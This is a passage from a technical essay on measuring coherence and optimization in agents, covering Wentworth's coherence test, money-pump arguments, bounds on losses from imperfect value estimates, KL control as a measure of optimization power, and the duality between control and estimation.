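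The test also requires knowing what the system would do in situations it hasn't faced, because a single run that ends at +1 is always consistent with pursuing +1.

According to Wentworth, the proof fails completely if part of the state is hidden, because assigning a value to each earlier state no longer makes sense. For example, the walker with the unreliable sensor aims to finish at +1 after a gust of wind. If the gust carries it to −1, it finishes at +1 when the sensor is right and at −1 when the sensor is wrong. An observer who sees only positions would conclude that it sometimes prefers −1 to +1 and sometimes the reverse, even though its policy is the best available for reaching +1.

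We could repair the test by assigning values to the walker's beliefs instead of its positions, but then we would need to know what it believes. Wentworth would like to derive both the beliefs and the values from the behaviour, but has not done so. A system can also store information in the world for later use, so some of its actions may look pointless to anyone who considers only where they lead.

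### Money pumps and other reasons for coherence

The usual argument for coherence involves a trader who would pay a cent to swap a cookie for a carrot, another to swap the carrot for pizza, and another to swap the pizza for a cookie. After three trades, they have a cookie again but are three cents poorer. More generally, someone whose preferences don't fit any utility function can be led into losing something for nothing, which gives them a reason to change those preferences. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) describes how people have used such arguments to predict that advanced AI will be goal-directed, meaning that it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed this inference, and Grace defends a version of it.

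Wentworth's theorem doesn't need a trader or any money. If a policy makes circular choices between all the final states, we can rule out every goal it might have had. The common objection that nobody is going to offer us exploitative trades, and that we would notice if they did, therefore doesn't apply.

One commenter replied that the theorem assumes most of what coherence theorems are supposed to prove. Coherence theorems normally start from preferences and show that a utility function must exist, a step the money pump argument supports. Wentworth instead starts with utilities over outcomes and asks which policies maximize them. This description is fair. We can use the theorem to check whether a given policy is coherent, but it gives no reason to expect an AI system's policy to be.

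AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* argues that incoherence is wasteful. Two people who want to drive to different places and keep taking the wheel from each other won't get far in either direction. This suggests that more coherent systems will on average push harder toward their goals, but it doesn't suggest that training will produce such systems.

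A different objection is that a sensible agent may fail the test. Commenting on *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes imagined Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to always act with honour and integrity. Bob will turn down a dishonest shortcut even if it would improve his final bank balance. Byrnes thought Wentworth's wording left out agents like Bob, because it allowed only for agents that coherently pursue a distant goal and for uninteresting things like rocks.

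In control theory, Bob has a running cost as well as a final cost. If we know what Bob's honour is worth to him, we can put it into the Bellman equation and check his choices as before. But if we can choose the running cost to fit whatever Bob does, he will always pass. A system that fails Wentworth's test is therefore not pursuing only a final outcome, but it may still care a great deal about one.

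### Measuring coherence against random policies

Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, propose a score for comparing how coherent policies are, which a pass-or-fail test can't do. They allow rewards at every step, so every policy is optimal for some reward function, but some policies are optimal for many more than others. A policy's score is the probability of getting it by drawing a reward function at random and then picking one of its optimal policies, divided by the probability of getting it by choosing every action at random.

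The numerator is hard to compute directly because very few reward functions make any given policy optimal. Instead, they mixed equal numbers of policies from the two sources and trained a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability q that a policy came from a reward function, the policy's estimated coherence is q/(1−q). To favour simple goals, they assigned rewards to a random number of transitions and set the rewards for the rest to zero.

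The experiment used 10,000 small deterministic environments, each with ten states and four actions. In every state, at least one action left the system in that state. Half of the environments had an optimal policy, computed with rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, and the other half had a random policy. The classifier's input did not include the rewards.

The best single predictor was how often a policy stayed put. Policies that stayed put in many states were less likely to have come from a reward function, which fits the never-moving policy in Wentworth's theorem. The next best predictor was the number of routes leading out of the states the policy visited, followed by how long the policy took to settle into a loop. Combining the features raised accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04.

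These results depend on the kind of environment. With randomized transition probabilities and 10,000 sampled reward functions, the most common optimal policy appeared only one to three times. Optimal policies were spread almost as evenly as random ones, so a policy gave little evidence of whether a system had a goal.

A follow-up, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* (2024), used Taxi, a game in which a taxi must pick up a passenger and drop them at the right place. It trained 50 policies on rewards given only in terminal states and 50 on rewards for every transition, then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. The classifiers' scores for new policies matched the author's expectations, including for good policies spoiled by changing 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops.

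But the scores of agents trained on the game's normal reward began to fall after about 10,000 episodes. The classifiers had learned from policies trained for only 1,000 episodes, so a lower score may just mean that an agent no longer resembled those examples. The author took this as a sign that the measure might not track coherence robustly.

### When a system is only nearly coherent

Real systems make mistakes, so an exact test will reject nearly all of them. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth expected the argument to weaken gradually as mistakes grow, but didn't work out how. The later theorem comes with a sketch of an approximate version. If a policy is always within ε of the best possible value, inconsistent choices between A and B show that their values differ by at most ε, whereas in the exact version they show that the values are equal. These differences can add up along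 a chain of comparisons, so ten links allow a difference of up to 10ε.

Dynamic programming bounds how much a system can lose by acting on an inaccurate table of values. The Bellman residual at a state is the amount by which the table fails the Bellman equation there. Suppose the final entries are correct, no residual is larger than ε, and the system always picks the action that looks best according to the table. One step before the end, an entry can be wrong by at most ε. Two steps before the end, it can be wrong by at most 2ε, because the earlier error carries over and the new residual can add another ε. With n steps to go, the table is therefore within nε of the best possible result. By the same reasoning, it is within nε of what the system will actually achieve, so the system does at most 2nε worse than the best possible result.

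If payoffs continue forever and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1, the errors add up to ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1−γ) instead. The bound becomes

max |V* − V^π| ≤ (2/(1−γ)) · max |V − TV|.

Both maxima run over all states. V* is the best achievable value, V^π is the value that the system's policy π achieves, V is the table, and TV is the table after recomputing every entry from the entries of the next states. The bound comes from *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions* (Williams and Baird, 1994). A similar bound in the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* uses the distance between V and V*, which we usually don't know. Computing the residual takes only the table and a model of the environment, so *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) uses it to check the quality of a policy after computing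 it. However, finding the largest residual means searching over all states.

A small residual guarantees a small loss, but the loss can also be small when the residual is large. Petrik and Zilberstein (2011), in *Robust Approximate Bilinear Programming for Value Function Approximation*, note that adding a constant to every entry in the table never changes which action looks best. If γ is 0.99 and we add 100 to every entry of a correct table, each residual is 1 and the bound allows a loss of 200, but the actual loss is 0. The residuals in this example are also much smaller than the errors in the values, which are all 100. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) explains that the residual is a poor substitute for the value error because errors in successive values can cancel.

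To measure the loss from behaviour alone, we need a different result, the performance-difference lemma of Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. It expresses the difference between any two policies as a sum of differences at individual steps. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, gives a version for tasks of fixed length. When the only payoff is the utility u of the final state, comparing a policy with the optimal one gives

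V*(x₀,0) − E[u(xₙ)] = Σ E[ V*(xₜ,t) − V*(xₜ₊₁,t+1) ],

where the sum runs over all steps and E averages over what happens under the policy. The proof is short. Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, and the last one, V*(xₙ,n), is just u(xₙ). Each remaining term is the expected fall in the best result still available. The best action causes no expected fall, and any other action causes a loss that it is then too late to recover.

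A walker starts at 0 and takes three steps, each +1 with probability 3/4 and −1 otherwise. Its reward is its final position. The highest final position it can still reach is its current position plus the number of remaining steps. A +1 step leaves this maximum unchanged and a −1 step lowers it by 2, so the expected loss is 0.5 per step and 1.5 in total. The walker therefore ends at +1.5 on average, instead of the possible +3.

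This accounting is exact, and it ignores mistakes in situations the system never enters, whereas the residual bound assumes the worst case. But it requires the optimal values. We could use the values of the system's own policy, but the lemma would then require averaging over the states that an *optimal* policy would visit, which the system may rarely reach. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of 50 states with the goal at one end, where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A system acting at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. Until then it receives no payoff, so nothing in its experience suggests that one action is better than another.

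### The share of the gap closed

A loss of 1.5 means little until we know how much there was to gain. We can define the share of the gap closed as

(default cost − achieved cost) / (default cost − optimal cost).

The share is 0 for a system that does as well as the default, 1 for an optimal system, and negative for one that does worse than the default. For the walker that steps right with probability 3/4, the cost is minus the end position. The default cost is 0, the achieved cost is −1.5 and the optimal cost is −3, so the share is 1/2. These costs are expected values, so a coin-flipping walker scores 0 even when it happens to end at +3.

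With utility as negative cost, the share becomes

(Eₐ[u] − E₀[u]) / (E*[u] − E₀[u]),

where E* is the average under the optimal policy. The denominator doesn't depend on what the system did, so this is a rescaled expected utility of the kind that Proposition 1 describes. Its advantage over the standard deviation as a unit is that we can read it directly.

It also works better over several steps. If the walker takes control one step at a time, each step closes 1/3 of the original gap, and the three shares add up to 1. This requires keeping the original default throughout. If we update the default after each step, the shares are 1/3, 1/2 and 1, which add up to more than 1.

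When the optimal cost equals the default cost, the share is 0/0. This happens if the goal is to reach +10 in three steps. It also happens for the earlier walker that incurs a cost of 2 for every step it chooses, because its best policy is to let the coin decide every step. In both cases no policy can do better than the default, so it seems right that the measure is undefined.

Like the failure rate, the share of the gap that an agent closes depends on which of its limits the optimal agent also has. The walker with the unreliable sensor closes 60% of the gap to an optimal walker that sees the gust clearly, and all of the gap to an optimal walker with the same sensor.

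The share doesn't measure how hard a task is. A perfect player of noughts and crosses scores 1, while a very strong chess program that sometimes misses the best move scores less. We don't know the optimal cost for chess, but we can put an upper limit on the share by using the best known policy in place of the optimal one, since any better policy would only widen the gap. The limit will fall each time someone finds a stronger player, even though the program we are measuring stays the same.

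## Control cost measured as information

To compare how hard two tasks are, we need to measure how much steering each one takes. KL control measures this as the KL divergence, in bits, of a system's controlled dynamics from its default dynamics. For some goals, the smallest divergence that achieves the goal equals Yudkowsky's optimization power.

### Paying to change the odds

In an ordinary control problem, the controller picks an action, and the dynamics turn that action into probabilities for the next state. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2007), Todorov lets the controller choose these probabilities directly. The controller can make a move more or less likely, but only if that move is possible by default.

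Let p(x′|x) be the default probability of moving from x to x′, and let π(x′|x) be the probability that the controller chooses. The running cost is

ℓ(x,π) = c(x) + D(π‖p),

where c(x) is the cost of being in state x. The second term, the control cost, is the KL divergence of the chosen next-step distribution from the default one.

*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) gives the example of a coin that the controller can bias, where heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. If we measure the divergence with natural logarithms, the best coin lands heads 27% of the time. The controller could make tails certain, but that would raise the control cost by more than it lowered the expected cost of heads. Ordinary control always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas here the optimal policy is usually random.

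### Finding the lowest cost

Consider a task with n steps. A path is a whole sequence of states from a given start x₀. It has probability p(path) by default and π(path) under the controller, and C(path) is the sum of its state costs, including the final cost. Kappen and colleagues find the best policy by working with whole paths:

1. The control cost of a step is the average of log₂[π(x′|x)/p(x′|x)]. Adding these logarithms over a path multiplies the ratios, and the product of the step probabilities is the probability of the path. The expected control cost of the whole task is therefore D(π‖p), now comparing distributions over paths.
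2. Since C equals −log₂ 2^(−C), we can move the state costs inside the logarithm. The expected total cost is the average, under π, of log₂[π(path) / (p(path)·2^(−C(path)))].
3. This is almost a KL divergence, but the denominators don't add up to 1. Their sum is Z = E₀[2^(−C)], where E₀ is the average under the default. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution, π*(path) = p(path)·2^(−C(path))/Z, and the total cost becomes D(π‖π*) − log₂ Z.
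4. The controller can change only the first term. A divergence is never negative, and it is 0 only when the two distributions are the same. The best choice is therefore π = π*.

The optimal cost-to-go from the start is what remains:

V(x₀) = −log₂ E₀[2^(−C(path))].

The best distribution that steering can produce is the default reweighted by cost. If one path has a cost 1 bit higher than another, steering halves its probability relative to the other. The controller can produce this distribution one step at a time, because the next step still depends only on the current state and the time. The formula for V involves only default behaviour, so in principle we could estimate the cost of perfect steering by watching an unsteered system.

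Todorov reaches the same result through the Bellman equation. If z(x) = 2^(−V(x)), the equation becomes

z(x) = 2^(−c(x)) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′),

and the best policy multiplies each default probability p(x′|x) by z(x′) and rescales the results to add up to 1. There is no longer a minimum to compute, so the equation is linear in z and much easier to solve. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, Todorov used it to recover all the shortest path lengths to a chosen router about five times faster than with dynamic programming.

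### Optimization power as the price of a guarantee

Suppose that the only requirement is to finish in a goal set G. All states along the way cost nothing, and the final cost is 0 inside G and infinite outside it. Then 2^(−C) is 1 for every successful path and 0 for every other path, so its default average is simply the default probability of success:

V(x₀) = −log₂ P(the final state is in G).

Let G be the set of outcomes at least as good as x. The right-hand side is then Yudkowsky's optimization power, OP(x), so OP(x) is the minimum control cost of guaranteeing an outcome at least as good as x.

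The control literature contains both halves of this link. Kappen and colleagues solve a puzzle about moving a tower of blocks by fixing the final arrangement and computing how the default would behave given that it ends there. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) derives the cost of specifying a target as minus the logarithm of its reference probability.

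For the walker, let the goal be to end at +1 or more. The table gives the best policy in each situation.

| Steps left | Position | Default probability of success | Cost-to-go (bits) | Best probability of stepping right | Control cost of this step (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.19 |
| 2 | +1 | 3/4 | 0.415 | 2/3 | 0.08 |
| 2 | −1 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | +2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
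| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A first step to the right leaves a 3/4 chance of success by default, and a first step to the left leaves 1/4. The best policy therefore makes a first step to the right three times as likely as one to the left. The control cost of this step is 0.19 bits. The expected remaining cost is 3/4 × 0.415 + 1/4 × 2 = 0.81 bits, so the total is 1 bit. The optimization power is also 1 bit, because the default probability of success is 1/2.

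A walker that always steps right also reaches the goal every time, but its control cost is 1 bit per step, or 3 bits in total. The extra 2 bits are the term D(π‖π*) from the derivation, because the best policy takes three steps to the right only a quarter of the time. These bits are wasted only because the goal is to finish at +1 or higher; guaranteeing a finish at +3 would require all 3 bits. Delay can also be wasteful. A walker that leaves its first step to the coin and then reaches the goal with as little control as possible uses 1.21 bits on average, compared with the minimum of 1 bit.

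The link with optimization power holds only for a goal chosen in advance. A walker that tosses a coin for every step has zero control cost wherever it ends up, because the cost is a property of its policy. If it happens to reach +3, Yudkowsky's measure still assigns it 3 bits, which is the control cost for a walker whose policy guarantees reaching +3.

A controller can also settle for less than certainty. If the default succeeds with probability P, succeeding with a higher probability s costs at least

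s log₂(s/P) + (1−s) log₂[(1−s)/(1−P)].

This is the divergence we get by recording only whether each path succeeds. The controller can achieve it by keeping the relative probabilities unchanged among the successful paths and among the failed ones. For the walker, a 90% chance of ending at +1 or more requires 0.53 bits. Raising the chance from 90% to 100% requires almost as many bits as raising it from 50% to 90%.

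### Adding up the steps

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure of optimization that adds up over a sequence, as information does. The control cost adds up this way because of the chain rule for KL divergence, which is the first step of the derivation. When the walker follows the best policy, its three steps have average control costs of 0.19, 0.31 and 0.5 bits.

We can also measure the cost along a single path. Todorov imagines the controller paying the system to depart from its default behaviour. Before each step, the controller sets a price for every possible next state, then pays the price of whichever state occurs. If the price is negative, the controller collects money instead. The price is log₂[π(x′|x)/p(x′|x)]. Under the best policy, if only the final state matters, this equals the amount by which the step reduces the cost-to-go.

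If the walker steps right, right and left, the control costs of the three steps are 0.585, 0.415 and 0 bits. If it steps left and then right twice, they are −1, 1 and 1 bits. The total is 1 bit for every path that reaches the goal. Each step's cost depends on how much the step changes the chance of success, which avoids the mismatch that comes from scoring steps as simply good or bad.

Control costs also add up when a goal is narrowed. Guaranteeing that the walker ends at +1 or more costs 1 bit. The lowest-cost walker that does this already ends at +3 a quarter of the time, so narrowing the goal to +3 costs another 2 bits, for a total of 3. Costs don't add up this way for every change of goal. If the walker that always ends at +1 or more becomes the new default, steering it to −3 costs infinitely many bits, whereas steering the original default there costs 3.

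### Averages instead of guarantees

A goal can also set a standard for the average result. Suppose we want the least control cost at which expected utility reaches some level m above the default average. The solution again reweights the default:

π*(x) = p(x)·2^(βu(x)) / Z(β),

where Z(β) makes the probabilities add up to 1 and β is just large enough for the average utility to be m. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. To see that it is the cheapest solution, take any distribution π. Its control cost is

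D(π‖p) = D(π‖π*) + β·E[u] − log₂ Z(β),

where E is the average under π. If that average is at least m, the cost can't be less than βm − log₂ Z(β), and π* costs exactly that.

Suppose the walker's utility is its final position and the required average is +1. Then β is 1/2, and the best policy is to step right with probability 2/3 at every step. The control cost is only 0.25 bits, but the walker ends below +1 about a quarter of the time. As the required average approaches +3, the control cost rises to 3 bits, whereas Garrabrant's reversed divergence grows without limit.

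The same tilted distribution is best for a controller that maximizes expected utility minus 1/β times its control cost. Such a controller will accept up to β bits of control cost for one more unit of expected utility. Doubling all the utilities and halving β leaves its behaviour unchanged. Comparing utility with control cost could therefore give utility a meaningful scale.

We can also limit the information used for control instead of penalizing it. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) describes an agent whose policy can depart from a prior policy by at most a fixed number of bits. With a limit of 1 bit, the walker can raise its average endpoint to about +1.96.

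The exchange rate between control cost and reward can change what a system pursues as well as how reliably it succeeds. Kappen and colleagues simulated two hunters on a small grid with a hare in each corner and a stag in the middle. Either hunter could catch a hare alone, but the more valuable stag required both. With the value of each animal held fixed, each hunter went for a hare when the control cost was high relative to the catch, and they caught the stag together when it was low.

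### Continuous motion

KL control has a continuous version called path integral control. The system has both drift and random noise, and a control u adds to the drift. Over a short time h, the control shifts the average next position by u·h. The noise spreads the next position in a bell curve with variance σ²h, which the control can't change.

The divergence between two bell curves with the same variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. In natural units, the control cost is therefore

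(uh)² / (2σ²h) = h·u²/(2σ²).

This is the quadratic effort penalty that engineers often use, with a particular coefficient. The optimal cost-to-go is again minus the logarithm of an average under the default dynamics, now taken over continuous paths.

According to *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012), Kappen developed the continuous version of the method and Todorov independently developed the discrete one. Both built on mathematical results that nobody had used to solve control problems for over thirty years. Roboticists have since used the method on real machines. In *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning* (Kinjo, Uchibe and Doya, 2013), a wheeled robot learned a model of its own motion and drove up to a battery. With a linear model and a quadratic cost, the method performed as well as the standard optimal controller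 for such problems.

Carius, Ranftl and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained stochastic optimal control with learned importance sampling*, controlled a four-legged robot by simulating many noisy futures and giving more weight to those with lower cost. Random noise rarely produces useful behaviour, so they sampled around an existing controller and corrected for its influence. The same rarity would make optimization power hard to measure by experiment, since estimating a score of 20 bits from default behaviour alone would require millions of runs to see even a few successes.

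### Where the assumptions fail

Control cost equals optimization power only if the controller can choose any probabilities. Suppose a gust of wind decides the walker's first step and the goal is to finish at exactly +1. The default probability of success is 3/8, which gives an optimization power of 1.42 bits. But the walker can't change the gust. The control cost of success is 1 bit if the gust carries the walker to +1 and 2 bits if it carries the walker to −1, so the average control cost is 1.5 bits, which is more than the optimization power.

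Restricting the walker's actions can also raise the control cost. Suppose there is no gust, but the walker can only fix each step's direction or leave it to a fair coin. Guaranteeing +1 or more then takes 1.25 bits instead of 1. In general, optimization power is a lower limit on the control cost, because removing a controller's options can't reduce that cost.

Todorov considers this the more significant limitation of the framework, since it rules out disturbances that the controller can't produce or oppose. He also gives a way to approximate ordinary control problems. The method chooses default dynamics and state costs that give every available action the right total cost, solves the resulting problem, and then uses the available action closest to the solution. In a problem about when to repair a machine, the resulting policy was 0.9% worse than optimal, while a random policy was 64% worse.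 The method is useful for finding good policies but not for measuring optimization, because the default dynamics are chosen to give the right costs rather than to describe what the machine would do if nobody repaired it.

Another assumption ties the control cost to noise. In the continuous version, the variance of the noise is in the denominator, so the control cost is higher for a less noisy system. If a target is one standard deviation away, random motion alone takes a particle past it 16% of the time, and guaranteeing that the particle gets there has a control cost of 2.7 bits. Halving the standard deviation of the noise puts the target two standard deviations away, which lowers the default probability to 2.3% and raises the control cost to 5.5 bits. Although most engineers would say that the less noisy particle is easier to control, it is harder to control by this measure because it is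 less likely to reach the target by chance.

Like Yudkowsky's measure, the control cost depends on the default and doesn't measure physical effort. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) begins with a molecule that moves freely in a box. Pushing it into a fraction p of the volume fixes −log₂ p bits and, at constant temperature T, takes at least −kT ln p of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A coin that can show heads or tails and a train that can face north or south each hold one bit when both states are equally likely. But turning a train around takes far more work than turning over a coin, so each device needs its own conversion from bits to energy.

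### The cost of deliberation

Ortega and Braun interpret the bits as the cost of making a decision. The default distribution describes what an agent would do without deliberating, and the steered distribution describes what it does after deliberating. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on probability, that it is higher for less probable results, and that the costs of successive narrowings add up. The only formula that meets these conditions is a positive constant times the negative logarithm of the probability.

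Ortega and colleagues connect this cost to search. An agent draws options at random until it finds one in the target set. If the target has probability P, this takes 1/P draws on average, and the cost in bits is the base-2 logarithm of 1/P. We can therefore convert optimization power into the average number of random draws needed to do as well. Reaching +3 takes 8 draws on average.

An agent that doesn't search blindly can do much less work. Suppose the walker needs to take 20 steps to the right. If it draws complete paths at random, it needs about a million tries. If it can check each step before taking the next, it needs only two tries per step on average, or 40 in all. The result measures 20 bits in both cases, because the number of bits measures how selective the result is, not how long it took to find.

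Ortega and colleagues suppose that an agent doesn't know its own limits. It tries to find the best option until its resources run out, and an outside observer can describe the result as a trade-off between utility and information. The agent therefore doesn't have to account for the cost of choosing, which would lead to an infinite regress because deciding how much to deliberate itself takes deliberation. Ortega and Braun give the example of drawing numbers from an urn and keeping the largest. With many draws, the distribution of the number kept comes close to an exponentially tilted one in which β corresponds to the number of draws, even though the agent never calculates a divergence.

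β can also differ between parts of a problem. A high value describes an agent that optimizes its actions almost perfectly, a value of 0 describes pure chance, and a very negative value describes an opponent that always does the worst thing for the agent. KL control is the special case in which every part has the same β. Setting the gust's β to 0 gives the correct cost of 1.5 bits for the walker that can't influence the gust.

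In *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, Tishby and Polani keep the ordinary actions and dynamics of a control problem and count information separately from reward. They define "information-to-go" as the information needed to specify future decisions, and derive a Bellman equation for the trade-off between this information and the value still to be gained. They do this because a simple organism or a minimal robot may be better off with a slightly worse policy that requires less information.

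A policy can score low on one measure of information and high on another. The policy of always stepping right departs from the fair coin by 3 bits, but its steps don't depend on the walker's position. The policy that guarantees +1 or more departs by only 1 bit, but it must depend on the walker's position at every step after the first.

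## The duality between control and estimation

To follow a policy that depends on its position, a walker needs to know that position. When its sensors are noisy, it has to estimate the position first. For an important class of systems, the estimation and control problems have the same equations, solved in opposite directions of time.

### One recursion, two problems

The linear-quadratic regulator is the standard controller for a system with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In one dimension, with state x and action u, the next state is ax + bu plus noise, and each step has cost qx² + ru². The cost-to-go has the form Pₜx² plus a constant from the noise. If we put this into the Bellman equation and minimize over u, the best action is −Gx, where the gain G = abPₜ₊₁/(r + b²Pₜ₊₁).

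The Kalman filter estimates the state of such a system from noisy measurements. The random part of the motion has variance s, and each measurement is cx plus noise of variance m. The filter predicts the next measurement, compares it with the actual one, and corrects its estimate by a fraction of the difference. It also tracks Σₜ, the variance of its prediction error.

The two quantities P and Σ obey these recursions, known as Riccati equations:

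Pₜ = q + a²Pₜ₊₁ − a²b²Pₜ₊₁² / (r + b²Pₜ₊₁)

Σₜ₊₁ = s + a²Σₜ − a²c²Σₜ² / (m + c²Σₜ)

Rudolf Kalman pointed out the duality between control and estimation in 1960. *Canonical Cortical Circuits and the Duality of Bayesian Inference and Optimal Control* (Doya, 2021) lists which parts of one problem correspond to which parts of the other.

| Regulator | Filter |
|---|---|
| Coefficient of the cost-to-go, P | Variance of the prediction error, Σ |
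| Cost of the state, q | Noise in the motion, s |
| Cost of the action, r | Noise in the measurement, m |
| Effect of the action, b | Sensitivity of the sensor, c |
| Works backward from the last step | Works forward from the first step |

In a system with several variables, a is a matrix, and we also have to transpose it. If the first variable influences the second in one problem, the second influences the first in the other.

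Suppose every coefficient is 1. Both recursions become "new value = 1 + old value/(1 + old value)". Starting from 1, they give 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and eventually settle at 1.618, the golden ratio. Both gains settle at 0.618, so the regulator cancels 62% of the displacement at each step, and the filter corrects 62% of the difference between the measurement and its prediction.

The pairings make intuitive sense. A regulator should steer hard when the cost function penalizes displacement heavily, and gently when it penalizes effort heavily. A filter should rely heavily on new measurements when large random disturbances move the state, and less when the sensor is noisy.

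The regulator calculation runs backward in time because it starts from the last cost, the only one that doesn't depend on later decisions. The filter calculation runs forward because it starts from the initial guess, the only estimate that doesn't depend on earlier measurements.

A deeper reason for the match is that choosing how much weight to give each measurement is itself a control problem, as *Arrow of Time in Estimation and Control* (Kim and Mehta, 2024) explains in general form. Suppose an unknown number has mean 0 and variance 1, and a sensor adds noise of variance 1. If our estimate is u times the reading, the mean squared error is (1−u)² + u². Now imagine a controller that starts at 1, moves a distance u toward 0, and tries to minimize the squared remaining distance, (1−u)², plus the squared effort, u². Both problems minimize the same sum, so the best u is 1/2 in both. With a series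 of measurements, this imaginary controller starts at the moment we want to know about and works back through the record to the initial guess.

The back half of the cerebral cortex mostly handles perception and the front half mostly handles movement and planning, but both have the same six-layer architecture. Doya uses the duality to suggest that the two halves may have similar circuits because they carry out similar calculations, a hypothesis for experiments to test.

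### Costs as unlikely observations

In *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (2008), Todorov argues that Kalman's match is an artifact of linear systems, because it relies on a matrix transpose, which has no obvious counterpart for a general nonlinear function. The match also pairs P with Σ, when P should correspond to 1/Σ. In KL control, an exponential turns costs into probabilities, and the curvature of a bell curve's negative logarithm is the inverse of its variance.

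In Todorov's alternative, the quantity z(x) = 2^(−V(x)) from KL control is a probability. Suppose nobody steers the system, and at each step a light turns green with probability 2^(−c(x)), where c(x) is the cost of the current state in bits. The light is always green in a state with zero cost and green half the time in a state with a cost of 1 bit. The probability that all the lights from now on will be green obeys the same recursion as z, so the two are equal. Estimation theorists call this probability a backward message, because it carries information from later observations to earlier states.

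Suppose the walker's only cost is its final distance from +3, in bits. Its four endpoints, from highest to lowest, give a green light with probability 1, 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. If a fair coin decides every step, the light is green 24% of the time, and the cost-to-go at the start is −log₂ 0.24, or about 2 bits. An observer who learns only that the light was green should conclude that each step went up with probability 4/5. The best KL controller also steps up with probability 4/5, because its behaviour is the default behaviour conditioned on green lights.

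Todorov's duality pairs the sensor with the cost of the state, and noise in the motion with the controller's influence. Kalman's duality instead pairs the sensor with the controller's influence, and the noise with the cost of the state. A P of 1.618 corresponds to an error variance of 1.618 in Kalman's duality but, in suitable units, 0.618 in Todorov's.

Todorov's correspondence turns any estimation problem of the usual kind into a control problem, but it turns a control problem into an estimation problem only if the problem has the special control cost of KL control. Todorov conjectures that other control problems may have no estimation counterpart. *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar, 2018) does reformulate ordinary control problems exactly, as a search among deterministic policies for the one whose behaviour has the smallest KL divergence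 from behaviour conditioned on success. The reformulated problem is as hard to solve as the original, because it reduces to the Bellman equation.

Kim and Mehta disagree with Todorov about why Kalman's duality was hard to extend. They attribute the difficulty to the imaginary controller having to work backward from the end while using only measurements that have already arrived. This conflict doesn't arise in a linear system with Gaussian noise, because we can fix the weights before seeing any measurements. For other systems, Kim and Mehta use equations that run backward in time but whose solution at each moment depends only on past measurements. If they are right, Kalman's duality extends beyond linear systems. It suits estimating the present state from past measurements, whereas dualities based on the logarithm of a probability suit reconstructing a whole path from a complete record.

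### Inferring actions from success

Reinforcement learning researchers have generalized the link between costs and probabilities into a method called control as inference. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) adds an "optimality variable" to every step, which equals 1 with probability e^r, where r is the reward for taking action u in state x. We then assume that all these variables equal 1 and infer which actions the system probably took.

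The rewards have to be zero or negative for e^r to be a probability, but we can meet this condition by subtracting the highest reward from all of them without changing the answer.

To find the answer, we compute backward messages as before. Let Q(x,u) be the logarithm of the message for a state and action. If every action is equally likely beforehand, then, apart from a constant,

V(x) = ln Σ e^Q(x,u) and π(u|x) = e^(Q(x,u) − V(x)),

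where the sum runs over the actions. V is a "soft" version of the value function. For two actions worth 10 and 0 it is almost exactly 10, the ordinary maximum, but for two actions worth 1 and 0 it is 1.31. The policy π is soft-optimal, meaning that it chooses better actions more often but not always.

This works well when each action has a deterministic result, but when results are random, it can favor bad gambles. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 3 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. The gamble's average reward is only 0.75, but its weight is (1/4)e³ + (3/4)e⁰ = 5.77, while the sure reward's weight is e¹ = 2.72. Conditioning on optimality therefore selects the gamble 68% of the time. Subtracting 3 from every reward turns these weights into probabilities, 0.29 and 0.14, but leaves their ratio unchanged.

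The inference is correct. If we learn that someone gambled and that things went well, we should raise our probability that they won, in this example from 25% to 87%. The mistake is to use the result as advice, because choosing the gamble doesn't make winning more likely. Levine describes the resulting policy as assuming some control over the dynamics. KL control makes the same assumption by allowing the walker to influence the gust.

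The repair is to let only the actions respond to the supposed success. We keep the true dynamics and look for the policy whose behaviour is closest, in KL divergence, to the conditioned behaviour. Statisticians call this variational inference, since it replaces an exact answer with the best one from a restricted family. The policy now maximizes expected reward plus the entropy of its choices, and the value of an action becomes

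Q(x,u) = r(x,u) + E[V(x′)],

where E is an ordinary average over the next state. The sure reward is worth 1 and the gamble 0.75, so the repaired policy takes the sure reward 56% of the time. If we multiply all the rewards by 10, it does so 92% of the time. As the rewards grow, the policy approaches ordinary optimal control.

### When the rewards are unknown

The repaired method still assumes that the effects of the system's actions are known. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) show what can go wrong when they aren't. In their simplest example, a system repeatedly chooses among N actions. The first gives a reward of 1. The second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. All the others give 0.999.

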